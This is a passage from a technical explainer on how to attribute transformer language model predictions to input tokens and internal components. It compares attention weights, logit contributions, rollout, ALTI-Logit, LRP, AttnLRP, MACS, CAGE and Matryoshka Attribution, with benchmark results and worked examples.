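They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph, and earlier researchers had found that many heads give the separators very large weights. But changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

On separators, the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended most to a separator tended to read the shortest vectors from it. These short vectors kept the products of weight and length small, so the separators seem to be attention sinks, like GPT-2's first token.

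For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The standard deviation of their vector lengths was 22% of the mean in an average head, so ranking these words by weight alone will often give a similar order. But rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to how common a word was. An unusual number could therefore contribute more than one would expect from its weight.

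Length has its own limitation, because it doesn't show whether a vector raised or lowered the logit of the token that the model chose.

### From one token to one logit

To find that out, we can follow a single token's vector to a single candidate. Let $T$ be the last position in the text and $u_w$ the column of $W_U$ that belongs to candidate $w$. Since a logit is a sum over components and a head's output is a sum over positions, the part of $w$'s logit that came from position $j$ through this head is

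$$C_w(j)=a_{Tj}\,x_jW_{OV}\,u_w.$$

This contribution is positive if what the head read at $j$ raised the logit of $w$, and negative if it lowered the logit. The normalisation steps complicate the formula, but they become simple multiplications if we fix their scaling factors at the values from the actual run.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used this decomposition on language models and also on translation. They trained a small German-to-English transformer and asked which German word each English word came from. They compared the answers with human annotations of 508 sentence pairs:

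| What identifies the German word | Alignment error |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6% |
| Weight multiplied by vector length | 41.4% |
| Contribution to the English word's logit | 26.0% |

These errors are for the best layer in each case. People's alignments show which word should have mattered, which may not be the word the model used. Still, a worse measure of the model's behaviour would be unlikely to agree so much better with those alignments.

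Part of the gain may come from the fact that a logit contribution counts only what affected the word being predicted, while attention can also relate to the word already written. In a similar system, Kobayashi and colleagues found that when the model had just written "a" and was about to write "student", earlier layers attended to "ein" (German for "a") and later layers to "Schüler" ("student").

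### Why this token and not that one

How much a token contributed to a prediction depends on the alternative it is compared with. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2 predicting "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". The word "dog" could explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", but not why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", since dogs also walk.

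A contrastive explanation subtracts the contribution to a rival candidate $f$:

$$C_{w-f}(j)=a_{Tj}\,x_jW_{OV}\,(u_w-u_f)$$

In this invented example, the text is "Tickets cost 40. After a rise of 5, they cost", and the model predicts "45". The table covers one head, which divides its attention among three tokens.

| Token | Weight | To "45" | To "50" | To "35" | "45" over "50" | "45" over "35" |
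|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 0.70 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "5" | 0.20 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "rise" | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The numeral "40" has by far the largest weight and contributes the most to the logit of "45". But it contributes just as much to the logits of "35" and "50", so it doesn't explain why the model preferred "45" to either of them. The preference over "50" comes from "5", and the preference over "35" comes from "rise", which has the smallest weight. The "40" might still explain why the model wrote a number at all.

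The sign of a contribution matters in real models too. Ferrando and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to predict which of two people received something. Among the heads in the last layers that rely on the right name, some raised that name's logit and others lowered it. Attention weights or vector lengths could look the same for both kinds of head.

The method also helps explain mistakes. When GPT-2 XL gave the wrong form a higher logit in a grammatical choice such as "has" or "have", the words that determine the correct form contributed less to the logit difference than when the model was right.

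### Following contributions through the layers

The calculation so far assigns each contribution to a position, but by the later layers a position contains information from other positions. When a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku read information about Zambia from the position of the word "a", this calculation would have assigned the contribution to "a". To assign it to the words the information came from, we have to trace the information back through the earlier layers.

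The simplest way is attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced. For each layer, rollout averages the attention patterns of all heads into one matrix $\bar A$. Half of each position's new vector is assumed to come from attention and half from what was already in the residual stream, a version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to images. Multiplying the layers together gives the total share of each input token:

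$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads the Aunt Sally text. In the second layer, the last "Aunt" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Sally". In the first layer, "Sally" gives 0.9 to the first "Aunt" and 0.1 to itself. Along this route, the first "Aunt" gets 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 and "Sally" gets 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. The induction head's own pattern would have shown no attention to the first "Aunt".

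Rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLP layers. It also ignores the candidate, so it gives the same result for "45" as for "50". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) says that rollout describes how attention would spread information, not how the model's internal vectors change.

Rollout also fits language models badly. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later position gave the first token 57% of its attention, the average in GPT-2 small, the first token would gain 28.5% of the remaining share in each layer and have 98% of the total after 12 layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* designed rollout for models that read in both directions. *AtMan* (2023) tried it on models that read from left to right and found large artefacts at the last image positions, which it suggested might come from the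 restriction on reading ahead.

ALTI-Logit, the full method in Ferrando and colleagues' paper, avoids some of these problems. It starts from the logit contributions and divides each position's contribution among the input tokens, using the vectors that attention moved as well as the weights. If $C_w^{\,l}(j)$ is the contribution of position $j$ in layer $l$, and $M^{\,l-1}_{js}$ is the share of that position's vector that came from input token $s$, then the token's total is

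$$\sum_l\sum_j C_w^{\,l}(j)\,M^{\,l-1}_{js}.$$

In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the word "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

ALTI-Logit credits an MLP layer's contribution to the layer itself rather than tracing it back to the input tokens. When GPT-2 reads a 5 and predicts 6, for example, the "5" gets no credit for whatever MLP layer 9 adds to the logit of "6".

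Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backwards through the model, including its MLP layers, dividing the relevance of each value among its inputs in proportion to what they added. If three inputs added 6, 3 and −1 to produce a value of 8 with a relevance of 4, they get 3, 1.5 and −0.5. Relevance passes back unchanged through the nonlinear activation functions inside MLP layers.

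### Holding the attention pattern fixed

All these calculations need simplifications, which Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The most important simplification concerns the attention weights, which depend on the text just as the value vectors do.

| Method | Attention weights | MLP layers | Depends on the candidate |
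|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | taken as given | ignored | no |
| ALTI-Logit | constant | contribution stops there | yes |
| LRP | constant | traced back | yes |
| AttnLRP | traced back to queries and keys | traced back | yes |

If a method treats the attention weights as constant, it assigns everything a head contributed to the value vectors. An induction head that copies "Sally" then passes all its relevance to the position of "Sally" and none to the second "Aunt", although a different word there would have produced a different query and perhaps a different answer.

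The omission is worse for Haiku's judgement of the banana. The colour word affects the concordance and discordance heads only through their queries. An attribution method that holds the attention pattern fixed would assign those heads' contribution to "banana" whether the colour word was "yellow" or "red", even though changing the colour alone changed the answer. QK attribution covers the omitted influence on attention, but it explains attention scores, not logits.

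AttnLRP, a variant of LRP, also assigns relevance to the attention weights. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each and traces the weight's half back through the softmax to the query and the key. The equal split is a convention, so how much relevance reaches the second "Aunt" depends partly on that choice.

Gradients can be computed without this simplification, but they don't add up to the logit. Eggen and colleagues' method starts by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. In the last attention layer, if we ignore the MLP layer and normalisation after it, this gradient is $x_jW_{OV}u_w$, so the product is the direct contribution $C_w(j)$. In earlier layers, the product also includes effects on where later heads attend. The method sets negative gradients to zero, so it can't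 show that a token counted against the answer.

### Which method finds the right word?

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verb forms' logits and checked how high it ranked the verb's subject. The score is the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so it is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

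| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, but they noticed that in Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit also gave a lot of importance to the marker at the start of the text. If the marker often ranks first, the subject can rank no higher than second, which would account for some of ALTI-Logit's drop. That doesn't explain why AttnLRP does worse on GPT-2.

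The scores depend heavily on how the benchmark works. An earlier benchmark from Ferrando and colleagues counted the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to another verb. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Another metric required a positive score for the subject and a score of zero or less for every other token. Under this metric, ALTI-Logit did worse than random on GPT-2 small, and a gradient method that had ranked subjects no better than chance did best.

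Even a good benchmark of this kind depends on an assumption about which words the model uses. If "many" appears before a plural subject, a model could use "many" to choose the verb, and a faithful explanation would lose points for crediting "many" instead of the subject. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of sentences for this reason.

### Testing a ranking by deletion

Deletion tests check a method's ranking of tokens without assuming which words matter. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked tokens and measures how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the change should be large after only a few deletions. A symmetric version repeats the test, deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first, and takes the difference between the two results.

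Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used both kinds of test on a method called MACS (Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score). MACS goes back to raw attention weights, but looks for tokens that get attention in every layer:

1. In each layer, take the largest weight that any head at the current position gives to the input token. (A small adjustment shares out attention to text that the model has already written.)
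2. Multiply this weight by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer without attention can't reduce the total to zero.
3. Multiply the results from all layers.

In a two-layer model, a token whose largest weight is 0.5 in both layers would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A token whose largest weights are 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.92 × 0.28 ≈ 0.26, although its average weight is the same.

The main test used Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The first column below shows how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. The second shows a symmetric deletion score, based on how much the model's response still overlaps with the original. The comparison method, AtMan, comes from the paper of that name. It changes the attention to input tokens and measures the effect on the output. The memory and speed figures come from a separate test in which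 the model summarised news articles.

| Method | Finding the answer | Deletion score | Peak memory (MB) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 17,998 | 5.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24,112 | 3.49 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16,253 | 1.66 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42,649 | 3.04 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | | |
| No explanation | | | 16,088 | 7.46 |

MACS did about as well as AttnLRP and used fewer computing resources. The memory and speed figures for rollout and AtMan cover only the articles that those methods could finish. MACS's advantage over rollout seems to come more from following only the direct attention from the current position, without adding up every indirect route, than from choosing the strongest head. MACS still scored 0.570 when the researchers averaged over heads instead, as rollout does.

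This task is favourable for attention because the tokens to find are the ones the model has to copy. The score for finding the answer comes from the best-scoring step of the response. In 98% of cases that step came before the model began to write the answer, so the attention wasn't just matching words the model had already written. But someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which step to look at. MACS uses neither the value vectors nor the candidate's logit, so it can't show why the model preferred one candidate to another.

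The deletion score is hard to interpret because it reflects what the model could have used as well as what it did use. Suppose a passage gives a date twice and the model reads only the first mention. If we delete either mention, the model answers from the other, and its probability of the right date falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. If we delete both, the probability falls to 0.10. A ranking that puts both mentions at the top will therefore score better than one that puts the mention the model read at the top and the other at the bottom, although the second ranking is more faithful.

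A model may also fail on a text with deleted tokens simply because it has rarely seen such texts. The symmetric score reduces this problem, since both deletion orders leave gaps, but some tokens matter to the model without being evidence for the answer. For example, removing an attention sink could disrupt many heads at once, so a method that ranked it first would score well. The MACS test deletes only words in the passage, so it avoids the start marker, but other tokens in the passage could also act as sinks.

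### When the model has written part of the reasoning itself

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "There are 40 tickets" and "Each ticket costs 5." The model writes "40 × 5 = 200" and then "The answer is 200." The last sentence may depend almost entirely on the model's own calculation, so a method that measures only its direct dependence on the prompt will miss most of what contributed to it.

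Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present a method called CAGE that follows these steps. It takes any existing method, scores every earlier sentence's influence on each sentence that the model wrote, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $A$ is the table of these scores, the total influence through every route is

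$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

In the ticket example, suppose the answer depends 0.9 on the calculation and 0.1 on sentence B, and the calculation depends equally on A and B. Sentence A then gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though its direct influence on the answer is 0, and sentence B gets 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five existing methods with and without the graph. They deleted prompt sentences in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE was better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 16% on mathematics problems and 11% on two other datasets.

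They also added irrelevant sentences to the mathematics problems and checked whether the relevant ones each received a fair share of the total. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But it didn't help one gradient method that already scored poorly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the score was 0.16 without the graph and 0.15 with it.

The deletion test replaced sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, so it used prompts unlike ordinary ones. Two of the five methods use the same replacement to compute their scores, which gives them an advantage over the others. They have this advantage both with and without the graph, so comparing those two conditions is still informative. A larger concern is that CAGE doesn't use negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence in the prompt made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept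 this limitation because negative values made the totals unstable, and they describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

### Learning which parts matter

Another approach is to train a ranking directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank a model's internal components, such as heads, MLP layers or the connections between them. Each component $H$ has a score $s_H$. At every training step, the method picks a random budget $k$ and calculates how much of each component's original activity to keep:

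$$\alpha_H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_H+c_k)}},\qquad \sum_H\alpha_H=k$$

The constant $c_k$ makes the values add up to the budget. Activity from a second prompt with a different answer replaces the rest, and training adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, a component that matters even in a small circuit ranks near the top. Each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones, like Russian dolls, which is where the name comes from.

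The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of 12 combinations of model and task, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark uses the same kind of faithfulness curve as the study of anchoring, but without a cap, so an average of 5.6 means the circuits produced a much larger logit difference than the whole model. Training had rewarded a large logit difference, which can be achieved by leaving out components that suppress the answer, even though they are part of how the model ordinarily behaves.

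Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose a second score, based on how often the circuit still prefers the right answer. This score can't exceed 1 and gives small circuits more influence. Their method also does well on it, which is better evidence that the method finds important components. In some versions they rank each head separately at each token, which comes closer to showing what a token contributed. But the ranking comes from training on many examples of a task, so it describes what usually matters for that task and may not describe what mattered for a particular answer.
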